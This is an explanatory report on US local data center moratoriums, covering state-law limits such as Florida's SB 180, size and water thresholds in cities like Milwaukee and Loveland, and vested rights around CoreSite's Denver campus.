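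Lakeland commissioners passed the ordinance 4–3 on August 3, and it took effect immediately, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers* (2026). It followed an uproar over Project Swan, a proposed 600,000-square-foot data center. California law would not allow the 4–3 margin or the refusal to process applications, so a council copying an ordinance from another state should check each provision against its own state's law.

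### Whether SB 180 blocks Florida moratoriums

The main legal risk for Alachua and other Florida communities is SB 180, a 2025 law that legislators presented as a way to speed up hurricane recovery. Laws of Florida's *Ch. 2025-190* (2025) gives its text. Until October 1, 2027, local governments in counties covered by three hurricane disaster declarations can't propose or adopt:

- a moratorium on building on property that the hurricanes damaged
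- "more restrictive or burdensome" changes to their comprehensive plans or land development regulations
- more restrictive or burdensome procedures for reviewing or approving site plans and development permits

Any measure that breaks these rules is void from the start. Busch (2026) reports in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida* that the disaster declarations covered every county in the state. Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, a planning group that wants the law changed. State officials have sent letters declaring local plan amendments void. A bill that would have narrowed SB 180 passed the Senate unanimously in 2026 but never got a hearing in the House.

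If SB 180 were the only relevant law, a challenger would have a strong case. Refusing to process applications for a year looks very much like a more burdensome review procedure, which the third prohibition bans. The first prohibition doesn't cover a data center moratorium on land that the hurricanes left undamaged, so a city could argue that legislators would have banned all moratoriums if they had meant to.

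A second law, SB 484, complicates this. The bill, Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development regulation for large electricity customers, defined as those with an expected monthly peak of 50 MW or more at one location. The section on local authority took effect when the bill became law, and most of the rest took effect on July 1.

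SB 484 doesn't mention SB 180. A city would argue that the newer and more specific law controls, and that legislators wouldn't have told local governments to plan for data centers while voiding new restrictions on them. A challenger would point out that SB 484 preserves only powers "granted by law," and that SB 180 had already cut those powers. In May, Pinellas County was waiting for legal opinions on this question, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*.

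The city's argument seems stronger for data centers of 50 MW or more, because otherwise the section on local authority would have little effect until late 2027. A pause on smaller data centers has much less protection. Leon County's 18-month moratorium, passed unanimously on October 13, applies to large-scale data centers (Harter, 2026, *Leon County commissioners approve data center moratorium*). Lakeland's ordinance covers data centers of any size, so a developer with a 20 MW project would have a better case against Lakeland than one with a 200 MW project.

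Many Florida governments have accepted the risk. Martin County, for example, passed a one-year moratorium 4–0 on October 27 (Sutton (2026), in *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*). These votes don't settle whether the pauses are lawful. Alachua's commission also voted 4–0 in August 2025 to join a lawsuit against SB 180 (Lightman (2025), in *Alachua City Commission increases water rates, joins lawsuit against SB180*).

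SB 180 is easy to enforce. Any resident or local business owner can sue, and is entitled to a preliminary injunction after filing a complaint that shows a violation, so a court could block a moratorium before trial. A successful challenger also recovers attorney fees. If a local government receives a written complaint, it can avoid paying those fees by giving notice within 14 days that it intends to repeal the measure, and then repealing it within another 14 days. A Florida council would benefit from deciding before it votes how it would respond to such a complaint.

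The dates also affect how long each government would have to adopt permanent rules before its moratorium ends. If Alachua adopted its 12-month moratorium later in October 2026, the moratorium would end only weeks after SB 180's restrictions are due to expire. The city could draft its rules during the moratorium and adopt them in those weeks. Leon County's 18-month moratorium would leave it about half a year. A future hurricane could eliminate that time, because SB 180 restarts the restrictions for a year in any county within 100 miles of the storm, Busch writes.

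A state-commissioned study of large data centers is due on July 1, 2027, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*. Lakeland's moratorium ends about a month later, so the city will have little time to use the study unless it extends the moratorium.

### Texas, North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky

The other four states' statutes are slower than California's and less open-ended than Florida's home rule. The table summarizes the main provisions. Legislatures amend these laws, so a city attorney should work from the current text.

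| State and statute | Who can use it | What the government must show | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Local Government Code chapter 212 | Cities | For commercial property, written findings that existing rules can't prevent overloaded infrastructure or harm to public health, safety or welfare | 90 days, extendable to 180 in total |
| North Carolina, General Statutes 160D-107 | Cities and counties | The problem, the alternatives considered, the approvals affected, the end date and a schedule of work | A reasonable period; an extension requires new facts and completion of the feasible work already promised |
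| Wisconsin, Statutes 66.1002 | Cities, villages and towns | A shortage of public facilities or a significant threat to health or safety, supported by a professional's written report | 12 months, plus one extension of up to 6 |
| Kentucky, Revised Statutes 100.201 | Cities and counties that have adopted planning goals | Interim land-use rules while planning work continues | 12 consecutive months |

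Fort Worth's council took a unanimous first step toward a moratorium on August 11, 2026. The 90-day halt would begin in February if the council approves it (Lopez 2026, *Data center moratorium takes first steps*). Ninety days is the Texas limit for commercial property. The hearings and written findings probably account for part of the six-month wait, during which developers can still apply. Such a long wait before a short halt could even lead developers to apply sooner, and Fort Worth would need to draft most of its new rules before the halt starts.

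Raleigh's council told the city attorney on September 15 to draft a six-month pause on approvals for major data centers. It scheduled a hearing for October 6, with 30 minutes for public comment, according to City of Raleigh's *City Council to Hold Public Hearing on Temporary Moratorium* (2026). North Carolina allows a simpler notice for a moratorium of 60 days or less, so a six-month pause needs the full zoning notice. The hearing announcement doesn't show whether the council adopted the pause. The state also requires a schedule of work, which is a good idea anywhere because it lets residents and developers check the city's progress.

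Wisconsin's statute covers rezonings and land divisions but not ordinary building permits, so it wouldn't stop a by-right project on a single existing lot. This limit is relevant to Milwaukee's terms, described in the next section. The professional's report also takes time and money, though it gives the city better evidence than a list of possible harms.

In Kentucky, the start date matters most. If Georgetown relied on the 12-month provision for its pause through June 30, 2027, the original moratorium can't have started before about July 2026. The same check applies to Lexington's extension.

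### Errors that can void a moratorium

Courts don't treat every mistake alike. They may overlook a typing error in a notice, but they are much less forgiving when a council skips a step that state law requires. These are the errors to check for before the final vote:

- The council counted votes against the wrong total. If the law requires four-fifths of the whole council, an absence has the same effect as a vote against.
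- The notice was late, or described a different measure. In *City of Sanibel v. Buntrock* (1981), a Florida appeals court invalidated a building moratorium because the city hadn't followed the state's notice procedure for land-use ordinances. A late change from 12 to 18 months, as apparently happened in Memphis, may require new notice in some states.
- The council acted by motion or resolution when it needed an ordinance. A resolution generally can't suspend a zoning code that the council adopted by ordinance.
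- The findings don't meet the state's test. "Data centers may cause harm" might be enough to justify a study, but it is weak evidence of a current and immediate threat in California.
- The moratorium stops something that the statute doesn't cover, such as application processing in California.
- The council extended the pause after it had expired, or passed a "new" moratorium for the same problem to get around a time limit.

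If officials find one of these errors early, the safest response is usually to repeat the whole procedure correctly. But the new moratorium may not cover applications that developers filed in the meantime, so the error can allow the project that prompted the vote to proceed.

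## Choosing which projects to cover and for how long: Milwaukee, Loveland and Berthoud

A council can follow state law and still pass a moratorium whose wording doesn't cover the project residents are worried about. Milwaukee's moratorium, passed on October 13, 2026, covers data centers of any size. Loveland, a city in northern Colorado, paused only those that use at least 10 MW or industrial-scale cooling. Its smaller neighbor Berthoud passed a one-year pause a week after Loveland's vote. The right scope depends mostly on what the existing code allows and how much land developers can find, so a threshold copied from another city may not stop any projects.

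### Megawatts, floor area or water use

Megawatts are usually the best basis for a threshold because they track a project's demand on the grid and, more loosely, its need for cooling. But thresholds vary widely, even among cities north of Denver. Broomfield's pause covers projects of 10 MW or more. Fort Lupton's council chose 5 MW at the first of two readings, according to The NoCo Herald's *Fort Lupton advances pause on 5-megawatt-plus data-center applications* (2026). Longmont's measure starts at 100 MW of projected or contracted peak demand, according to Hoodline's *Longmont Pulls Plug on Mega Data Centers* (2026).

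Floor area is easier to check because planners can read it off a site plan. Madison, Wisconsin, paused data centers larger than 10,000 square feet, according to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions*. Mattoon, Illinois, set its threshold at 21,780 square feet, or half an acre (City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026)).

Two buildings of the same size can draw very different amounts of power. According to Naked Denver's *Denver Moves to Pause New Data Center Proposals*, CoreSite's full campus in Denver would fit 60 MW into roughly 600,000 square feet. That is about 10,000 square feet per megawatt, compared with about 1,900 at the Vantage campus in Port Washington.

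Durham County, North Carolina, exempts data centers under 100,000 square feet from its nine-month moratorium. The exemption would allow a data center of about 10 MW at CoreSite's density, or about 52 MW at Port Washington's. The Research Triangle Foundation, speaking for 400 companies, asked commissioners to keep the exemption. Haw River Assembly, which campaigns to protect the Haw River, argues in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* that floor area is a poor guide to a data center's effect on a river because water demand rises with megawatts. The group is right about floor area, but the cooling method can matter as much as the megawatts.

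A water threshold addresses that harm directly but is harder to enforce. At the rates calculated earlier for a 75 MW site, a 20 MW data center with cooling towers would withdraw about 120,000 gallons on an average day. If it used dry coolers and evaporated water only in hot weather, it would withdraw about 15,000 gallons on an average day and 99,000 on the peak day. A threshold of 50,000 gallons a day would cover the dry-cooler design only if the ordinance applied it to peak-day withdrawals. Developers can also change the cooling design after they apply.

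### Milwaukee's moratorium covers any size

Milwaukee first tried to write permanent rules without a moratorium. A council committee sent a zoning ordinance to the City Plan Commission in June, according to Hoodline's *Milwaukee Panel Slams the Brakes on Big Data Center Builds* (2026), but the work was delayed until October at the earliest. Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic then proposed a moratorium to keep developers from applying before the rules were ready. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium* quotes her describing "a market that's moving way faster than we can react and regulate."

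The moratorium was also slow. A committee postponed its vote in August, and the full council didn't vote until October, so the old code stayed in force all summer.

The final vote was 13–0, with two members excused. Jannene (2026), in *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*, gives the main terms:

- The moratorium generally bars the construction of new data centers and the expansion of existing ones.
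- It lasts one year or until the city adopts permanent rules, whichever comes first. State law allows a six-month extension.
- Developers can still seek a "detailed planned development", a zoning change for one specific site. It needs public hearings and the approval of both the City Plan Commission and the Common Council.

The last provision makes Milwaukee's measure less strict than a full halt, because a developer with a strong proposal can still ask for approval during the year, which the council can grant or refuse. In effect, the city has temporarily replaced staff approval with a political decision on each project.

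Building Advantage, a construction industry group, and the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce argued that a moratorium could reduce investment, jobs and tax revenue. Council President José Pérez had also urged planners to consider the fiscal benefits. The planned development route partly addresses these objections, but it is risky for developers, who must pay for detailed plans and go through hearings before the city has written the standards it will eventually apply. A large company can afford this more easily than the owner of a small data center who wants to add a room of servers.

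Russell Stamper, another alderman, co-sponsored the ordinance. In *Why We Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*, he and Dimitrijevic describe the choice as whether residents "help write the rules, or simply live with them."

The best argument for covering data centers of every size is a proposal for a vacant Walmart at Midtown Center. A developer proposed a mixed-use project there that included a 19,000-square-foot data center. In an earlier version of its rules, the city had considered a threshold of 20,000 square feet, which would not have covered this data center. Jannene doesn't suggest that the developer chose the size to stay below the threshold. The developer dropped the data center after sustained public opposition, before the moratorium existed.

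A moratorium on only hyperscale data centers would have had even less effect in Milwaukee. The city's planning manager, Tanya Fonseca, doesn't expect any because little land is available. Smaller projects in existing buildings are more likely. In Chicago, for example, a developer wants to convert several floors of a historic office building and put backup generators on the roof.

Wisconsin's moratorium statute covers rezonings and land divisions but not ordinary building permits. Milwaukee did almost the reverse by blocking construction and leaving a rezoning route open. The city could argue that it used its general zoning power instead of the statute.

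A November 9 Urban Milwaukee headline, linked from Dimitrijevic and Stamper's essay, reads "Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee's Data Center Moratorium". This presumably refers to the Forest County Potawatomi, a tribal nation that owns a casino in the city. The dispute could be over the planned development route or, if the land is held in trust for the tribe, over whether city zoning applies there at all.

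### Loveland's 10 MW threshold

Loveland acted before anyone had applied. In June, Councilor Sarah Rothberg asked for a moratorium on large data centers (1310 KFKA's *Data Center Options To Be Considered By Loveland City Council*). In early September, residents filled the council chamber with "No Data Centers" signs (1310 KFKA's *Loveland City Council Backs Pause On Large Data Centers*). The council adopted the pause on September 15.

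Loveland's pause covers land-use applications for data centers that use at least 10 MW or have industrial-scale cooling, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland pauses data center land-use applications at 10 megawatts and above* (2026). The Herald uses AI to write its articles from local government documents, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check the ordinance.

Loveland had a good reason to act early. Its 2018 code, written before large data centers were a well-defined use, allows every type of data center by right in six zones, with no hearing or public outreach (The NoCo Herald, *Loveland staff propose public hearings for larger data centers*, 2026). Without the pause, city staff would have had to approve a 200 MW data center that met the ordinary standards. Staff also raised concerns about noise, heat, and how close data centers could be to homes, schools and environmentally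 sensitive areas.

City staff have proposed using 10 MW in the permanent rules as well. Data centers above that size, or with industrial cooling, would need a neighborhood meeting, a Planning Commission hearing and a council vote. Smaller ones without industrial cooling would still be allowed by right. The proposal, as reported, covers projects of "more than" 10 MW and those "under" 10 MW, so the final text also needs to cover projects of exactly 10 MW.

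Council members haven't agreed on which data centers to allow. One wanted more information before ruling out a colocation project that might benefit the city, and another wanted to ban hyperscale data centers. A third also opposed hyperscale projects and asked whether the code could handle colocation data centers of up to 25 MW.

The Loveland council will hold its next study session, on power and water, on December 8, and utility officials and consultants are due to speak, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland Council to hold Dec. 8 study session on data center power* (2026). Staff plan to consult the Planning Commission in January before drafting the rules.

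### Berthoud's one-year pause

Berthoud's Board of Trustees voted 5–2 on September 22 for a year-long moratorium on data center applications, according to *Berthoud OKs 1-year pause on data-center applications* (Heltzell, 2026). It isn't clear whether the ordinance sets a size threshold or what the town plans to study.

Berthoud's location is one plausible reason for the vote. The town straddles Larimer and Weld counties. Larimer paused applications, and its commissioners considered a further extension in July, according to Larimer County. Weld's commissioners instead voted 4–1 in April to add data centers to the county code. Among other changes, they asked for proof of a water supply and a letter from the electric utility confirming that it will serve the site (Weld County, 2026). Neither county's zoning applies inside the town. Once Loveland had paused large projects, a developer looking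 for a site nearby could have turned to Berthoud.

### Which of three projects each moratorium would stop

Three hypothetical data centers have peak demand of 2, 20 and 200 MW. All are new, stand-alone buildings with no earlier approvals. The smallest uses ordinary air conditioning, and the other two use industrial-scale cooling.

| Project | Milwaukee | Loveland | Berthoud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MW | Stops it, unless the city approves a planned development | Lets it apply | Stops it if there is no size threshold |
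| 20 MW | Stops it, unless the city approves a planned development | Stops it | Stops it unless the threshold is above 20 MW |
| 200 MW | Stops it, unless the city approves a planned development | Stops it | Almost certainly stops it |

Milwaukee and Loveland differ most on small projects. The data center in the Midtown Walmart would have drawn about 2 MW at CoreSite's density and just under 10 MW at Port Washington's, so it would have fallen below Loveland's power threshold either way. Loveland's pause might still cover a small project with cooling towers, depending on how the ordinance defines industrial-scale cooling.

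The same three projects fare differently elsewhere. Their floor areas in this table are 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million square feet, based on an assumed 10,000 square feet per megawatt.

| Place | Threshold | Stops 2 MW? | Stops 20 MW? | Stops 200 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison, Wisconsin | Over 10,000 square feet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mattoon, Illinois | Over 21,780 square feet | No | Yes | Yes |
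| Durham County, North Carolina | 100,000 square feet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fort Lupton, Colorado (as proposed) | 5 MW | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broomfield, Colorado | 10 MW | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longmont, Colorado | 100 MW | No | No | Yes |

At Port Washington's power per square foot, the 20 MW building would have only about 38,000 square feet, and Durham County's moratorium would not cover it. Madison's moratorium would not cover the 2 MW building.

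### How a project can avoid a threshold

The simplest way to avoid a size threshold is to divide the project. Where the threshold is 10 MW, a developer could apply for three 9 MW buildings, or build one now and the others later. Broomfield's definition counts the projected load "across one or more buildings", according to the summary in Hoodline's *Broomfield Slams Brakes On Mega Data Centers* (2026). An ordinance can go further by adding up all phases and all adjoining lots under common control.

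Broomfield's moratorium covers both new and expanded data centers, according to Denver7's *Broomfield approves 18-month pause on data center development* (2026). Minneapolis also covers "re-established" ones, which should stop owners from avoiding the moratorium by reopening a closed data center. An ordinance that covers expansions should also say whether its threshold applies to the added power or to the new total. If an 8 MW data center adds 4 MW, the total exceeds a 10 MW threshold but the addition does not.

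The ordinance should also specify which megawatt figure it uses, since IT power is lower than peak power. Longmont's wording is useful because it counts either projected or contracted peak demand. A developer who reserves 120 MW from the utility can't avoid the measure by forecasting that the site will use only 90 MW.

Some developers may convert an existing building. The ordinance before Savannah's council in August covers both new development and conversions at 10 MW or more. It also separately prohibits turning warehouses and large industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet into data centers, according to City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026). The size-based prohibition helps if the developer hasn't disclosed how much power the site will use.

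A "principal use" test creates a different gap. Madison's moratorium applies only where a data center is the main use of the property, and Cleveland's covers only stand-alone, principal-use projects (City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026)). The test sensibly exempts a hospital's server room, but it could also have exempted the Midtown data center, which was one part of a mixed-use development. A draft definition in Rochester, New Hampshire, covers a building "or any portion thereof" used primarily for data processing (City of Rochester's *City Council Holds Public Hearing to Discuss Data Centers in Rochester* (2026)). That wording would apply to a commercial data center on one floor of an office building. On its own, it could also apply to a hospital's server room, but the draft lists exclusions. A council that borrows the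 definition should check that those exclusions include equipment that mainly serves the organization on the site.

Exempting particular places can allow more data center development than a council expects. Minneapolis exempted downtown data centers smaller than 350,000 square feet, according to Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis data center moratorium* (2026). A data center of about that size would need roughly 35 MW at CoreSite's power density and 180 MW at Port Washington's, although that much power might be hard to get downtown. Jefferson County, Colorado, excluded land already zoned for data centers through a planned development (Denver7's *Jefferson County imposes temporary moratorium on development of new data centers*). Before adopting such an exemption, officials should map the land it covers and ask the utility how much power could reach it.

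### Broad or narrow coverage

A narrow moratorium avoids stopping projects that nobody objects to. Officials in Woodland Park, Colorado, worried that a moratorium could cover ordinary server rooms, according to News From The States. A narrow moratorium is also easier to justify, because evidence about a 200 MW campus is a weak reason to pause a 2 MW building.

Residents also object to smaller projects. The city council in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium after residents filled the room. One of their concerns was a proposed 54,000-square-foot data center, which MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes as smaller than most hyperscale data centers in the state.

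A built-up city like Milwaukee has a strong case for covering data centers of every size, as long as the ordinance exempts ordinary server rooms. Loveland's threshold is reasonable if the city's main worry is strain on the power and water systems. But it does little about noise, because a developer can still build a 9 MW data center by right, without a hearing. A council in that position could keep the threshold and add a second test, such as pausing data centers of any size within a set distance of homes.

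### How long the pause should last

Moratoriums typically run from 45 days to a year, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2026). State law may limit their length. Within any such limit, a council should estimate how long the study, drafting, notice and hearings will take, then add some time for delays.

Loveland's timetable does this fairly well. Staff say the 12 months began in October 2026 and hope to have rules ready for the council by late spring or early summer, according to The NoCo Herald's *Loveland’s yearlong data-center moratorium began in October, staff says* (2026). That would leave at least three months to spare. Cleveland set a three-month moratorium, through October 16, with a possible three-month extension. Savannah's draft moratorium would last 155 days. These shorter periods limit the cost to developers but leave little time if a consultant delivers late or a planning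 board sends the rules back.

Longer pauses need a different justification. Broomfield chose 18 months, and Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, chose five years. Lochbuie's mayor, Jamie Jeffrey, cites Colorado's strained water supply and says one large data center can use as much water as the whole town (*My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, 2026). A water shortage can outlast a one-year study, but a town doesn't need five years to write zoning rules. A pause that long is closer to a ban, and it would be easier to defend if the town reviewed the water evidence every year.

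The start and end dates can also leave gaps. Loveland's council voted on September 15, but the pause began in October, so developers had at least two weeks to file applications, though none did. A similar gap could open when the pause ends. In both Loveland and Milwaukee, that happens when the city adopts permanent rules. If those rules take effect a few weeks after the vote, the old code could apply in between, and Loveland's old code allows data centers of any size by right in six zones. A city can prevent this by writing the ordinance so that the pause lasts until the new rules take effect.

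## Dealing with projects already approved: CoreSite in Denver

A moratorium usually can't stop a data center that already has its permits and is under construction. Denver passed a one-year moratorium in May 2026, largely because of a data center that CoreSite was building in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood. The first building went ahead, but the moratorium delays the two that CoreSite plans beside it. Denver can still regulate how the first building operates, though it has almost no chance of removing it.

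### When a project is safe from new rules

A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force at an earlier date. States set that date differently. The last column of the table covers a moratorium that a council passes after a developer applies for a building permit but before officials issue it.

| State | When the right vests | Can the moratorium stop the project? |
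|---|---|---|
| Washington | The developer files a complete building permit application | No |
| Texas | The developer files the first permit application for the project | Generally no |
| Virginia | The local government grants a significant approval for a specific project, and the developer then spends heavily in good faith | Yes, unless an earlier approval, such as a rezoning, already counts |
| California | The developer has a building permit and has done substantial work in good faith | Yes |

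Spending alone usually doesn't give a developer a vested right to build. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a California developer had spent more than $2 million preparing land for housing, but the state's supreme court found that it had no vested right because it had no building permits.

A developer in Colorado can gain a vested right in two main ways. Under the state's court decisions, the developer needs a building permit and must have taken substantial steps in reliance on it. Under the state's Vested Property Rights Act, the developer generally gets three years of protection if a local government approves a detailed plan for the site after notice and a public hearing. During that time, the government can't block the project without the developer's consent unless it finds a serious hazard or pays the developer's costs since the approval. Under the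 act, the rules in force when a developer submits such a plan also govern the decision on it, with an exception for urgent threats to health and safety.

CoreSite's first building had no public hearing, so the company would probably rely on the court-made rule. Its permit and nearly finished building give it about as strong a claim as a developer can have.

Many councils exempt approved projects explicitly. Charlotte's exemption also covers rezonings the council has already adopted, according to City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

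### How CoreSite got its approval

Elyria-Swansea is a neighborhood in north Denver with a long industrial history. Smelters left lead and arsenic in the area's soil, and Interstate 70 has run through the neighborhood since the 1960s. Naked Denver's *4900 Race Street* mentions the nearby Suncor oil refinery. CoreSite's land, at 49th Avenue and Race Street, used to be a concrete plant. CoreSite says it spent nearly $743,000 cleaning up soil there and removed enough asbestos-laden material to fill 175 dump trucks.

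CoreSite announced in December 2023 that it had conceptual approval for three buildings totaling about 600,000 square feet and 60 MW, according to APMdigest's *CoreSite Announces Major Expansions in New York and Denver Data Center Campuses*. The 60 MW covers only IT power. The Colorado Sun (2026) puts the full campus at 65 to 75 MW and the first phase at about 18 MW. By comparison, Denver's airport uses around 45 MW, according to Denver7's *Data Center could use more power than DIA*. An energy analyst who opposed the project put the campus at roughly 200 MW (The Denver Gazette, 2026), but CoreSite's plans don't support a number that high.

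CoreSite also sought a 15-year tax rebate that would have returned half of the sales and use tax from establishing the campus, up to $9 million, according to *CoreSite seeks tax rebate for Denver data center* (Oladimeji, 2024). News coverage doesn't make clear whether the city granted the rebate or CoreSite dropped the request. Council President Amanda Sandoval later apologized to residents for not stopping the project when the company asked for the money.

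The rebate would have been small next to the revenue CoreSite promises. The company cites a city estimate of more than $200 million in local sales and use taxes over 20 years, plus $5.5 million a year in property taxes. If the sales and use taxes arrived evenly, half of them would reach the $9 million cap in under two years. But CoreSite also says it has generated just over $5 million in city taxes in more than 20 years in Denver, not counting what its customers paid. The new estimate must therefore depend heavily on customers buying equipment, and a council should ask how far it would fall if they bought less.

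The city approved the first building as a "wholesale trade or storage" facility, according to Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026). Darrell Watson, the council member for the area, said CoreSite could build by right, without community meetings or a council vote. The Pagosa Daily Post says Colorado Public Radio first drew attention to the project in mid-October 2025, when three floors of steel were already standing. By the time most residents could have heard about the data center, it was probably too late to stop the first building.

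### Residents' objections and CoreSite's answers

The building is less than a block from a park, a recreation center, a health clinic and affordable housing for seniors, according to KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers reject environmentalist-backed effort to regulate data centers* (2026). In its answers to residents' questions, CoreSite says it received its permit a year before the senior housing project did and wasn't initially aware of the project. If so, the city allowed the housing beside an industrial site that already had a data center permit. That weakens the complaint that CoreSite chose to build next to seniors' homes, though it doesn't make the location any better for the people who live there.

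CoreSite expects the first building to use an average of 115,000 gallons of water a day, about 75% of which would evaporate. That is more than six times the average for a large office building, although the company describes data centers as "essentially large office buildings". Cole's *Colorado killed its only data center water bills* gives an estimate of 235,000 gallons a day for the whole campus. The first building would use nearly half of that water but provide less than a third of the campus's computing power. Either the later buildings would use much less water per megawatt or one of the estimates is wrong, and Denver should find out which before it considers another permit.

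Diesel generators are the main air pollution concern. Capital & Main's *As States Spend Millions to Woo Data Centers* described 14 of them, each the size of a shipping container, lining the building. CoreSite's *DE3 Construction Update* (2026) said in June that there were six "for now", for testing and commissioning, so the two counts may not cover the same equipment. The state permit allows the generators to run only in emergencies and for maintenance and testing, so pollution should be low on an ordinary day. But residents already live with pollution from a highway and a refinery, and the generators would add to it during a long outage.

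Hundreds of people attended a community meeting about the project on February 24, and many criticized CoreSite for staying away. The company said it was worried about its employees' safety. Organizer Alfonso Espino asked why the planning department hadn't required a large development review, and why the city wasn't talking about refusing the second and third buildings outright.

CoreSite says it runs data centers for many customers rather than hyperscale AI sites, and that they support services such as 911 calls, telehealth and online banking. It told Axios that its facilities don't train AI models, though they do support AI applications such as voice assistants. This is a fair answer to people who picture a gigantic AI campus, but it doesn't address objections to the fans, generators and water use, which depend on the equipment rather than on what the computers are doing.

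### Two state bills that failed

Denver acted partly because the state legislature passed neither of two competing data center bills in its 2026 session. Both died after heavy lobbying, the Colorado Sun reported on June 18. One would have given data center builders long-term tax breaks. The other, which environmental groups supported, would have required renewable power for new data centers and protected other customers from rate increases.

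| | House Bill 1030 | Senate Bill 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Attract data centers | Regulate large data centers |
| Main terms | Full state sales and use tax exemption for up to 20 years, with a possible 10-year extension | Renewable energy, reporting of water and energy use, public hearings and community benefit agreements |
| Supporters | Industry and labor groups | Environmental groups |
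| Final committee vote | May 7, 11–2 against | May 11, 9–0 to postpone indefinitely at the sponsor's request |

The tax terms come from the law firm Spencer Fane's *Data Centers in Colorado*, and The Durango Herald reported the House vote in *Effort to attract data centers to Colorado with tax incentives fails*.

Anger in Elyria-Swansea prompted the Senate bill's community review provisions, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *Why Did the Data Center Bill Have to Die?*. Yet the bill might not have covered CoreSite's first building, which caused that anger. The Colorado General Assembly's *Large-Load Data Centers* (2026) gives thresholds of more than 30 MW of peak load for one new data center, or more than 60 MW for several together. The building falls below the 30 MW threshold, though the full campus would exceed 60 MW.

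The House sponsor, Alex Valdez, said his bill's failure signaled to industry that Colorado "remains closed" (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The Senate bill's sponsors plan to try again in 2027, according to Westword's *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers*. A new state law could come just as Denver is finishing its own rules.

### What Denver's moratorium covers

The Denver City Council voted unanimously for the moratorium on May 18, 2026, and it took effect on May 21. It applies where a data center is the primary use of a property (The Gazette, *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*, 2026). The city can't accept, process or approve zoning permits, site development plans or related amendments for these data centers. Telecommunications facilities and projects that already have permits are exempt (Oladimeji, *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on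 Data Centers*, 2026).

The pause lasts until May 21, 2027, or until the city adopts new rules, whichever comes first. Mayor Mike Johnston has said the city could extend it, heavily restrict new data centers or ban them.

Business and labor groups objected at the May hearing. Daniel Riley of the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation agreed that residents' questions about energy and water were legitimate but called a blanket moratorium the wrong tool. Sergio Cordova of Denver Pipefitters Local 208 argued that data centers also provide long-term work in maintenance and upgrades. Jesus Loaiza instead asked for a ban, telling the council that "a pause is not enough," according to Denver7's *Denver City Council unanimously approves one-year moratorium on new data center construction*.

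### What happens to the second and third buildings

*Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that the moratorium blocks CoreSite's two additional buildings. City planners had told Axios in March that it wouldn't stop future phases, which would have to follow any new rules. Both descriptions are right, because CoreSite can't get permits for the buildings during the pause but can apply afterward under whatever rules then exist.

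CoreSite could argue that it has a vested right to the whole campus because it bought and cleaned up the land with three buildings in mind. The claim looks weak on the published facts, because conceptual approval isn't a building permit and the company has no permits for the later buildings. It would be stronger if the city had approved drains, roads or power equipment sized for all three buildings.

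A bigger risk for Denver is that the moratorium could end before new rules take effect. Recommendations for those rules are due by May, and the council expects to consider them in the summer, according to Axios, but the moratorium ends on May 21. Unless the council extends it, the old code will apply again for weeks or months, and CoreSite could apply to build by right. If Colorado's law on pending applications covers CoreSite's site plans, filing them during that gap could also lock in the old rules. The mayor's office and the moratorium's sponsors agree that they should extend the deadline if necessary, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*, and they should do so well before May 21.

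### What a city can still do about an approved site

**The city could apply new operating rules.** Watson says the first building will have to comply with any regulations the city adopts, but this is probably true of only some rules. A city can usually apply reasonable new limits on noise or pollution to existing businesses. It probably couldn't enforce a new minimum distance from homes, because the building can't comply without moving and zoning law generally lets existing uses continue. Colorado's act doesn't shield projects from general rules such as building and fire codes, so a noise limit on all industrial equipment would be easier to defend than one written only for data centers.

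**Enforcing the permits.** A vested right protects only what the permits allow. Axios reported that Weld County has more than once ordered the developer Global AI to stop building without authorization at a site near Windsor. Baxtel's *Data Center News* reported that state regulators allege the operator QTS built new data centers in Aurora without the required air permits. Nothing similar has surfaced at CoreSite's site. Denver could still ask the state for the generators' running hours and measure the noise before and after the building opens.

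**Negotiating an agreement.** On February 13, residents gave CoreSite a proposal for a "durable, binding, enforceable agreement", according to El Semanario (2026). CoreSite said in March that it also wanted a binding agreement, and the city sponsored mediation. The two sides were still talking in June, and CoreSite says on its community page that it is "exploring" an agreement.

Without a signed contract, residents depend largely on the company's goodwill. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that informal contributions from developers aren't always legally enforceable. CoreSite has donated a game room to the local recreation center and plans new sidewalks and 75 trees. These benefit residents but don't limit noise or generator use. A useful agreement would set measurable limits, require regular reports on water use and generator hours, specify penalties, and bind any later buyer of the site. The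 reports are especially important because the Federation of American Scientists found that utilities and communities have no standard data for checking a data center's actual use against what its developer promised.

**Conditions on later phases** are Denver's best source of leverage, because CoreSite has built only one of the three data centers planned for the site. If the new rules replace by-right approval with a hearing and a council vote, the council could require quieter cooling, cleaner generators or a cap on the campus's total water use. It would need to tie those conditions to the effects of the new buildings. It couldn't make CoreSite rebuild the first building, but the company might agree to improve it in return for permission to expand.

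Under the state act, a government can override a developer's vested right to build by compensating the developer for its costs. This may be realistic when little has been built, but it would be extremely expensive for a nearly finished data center.

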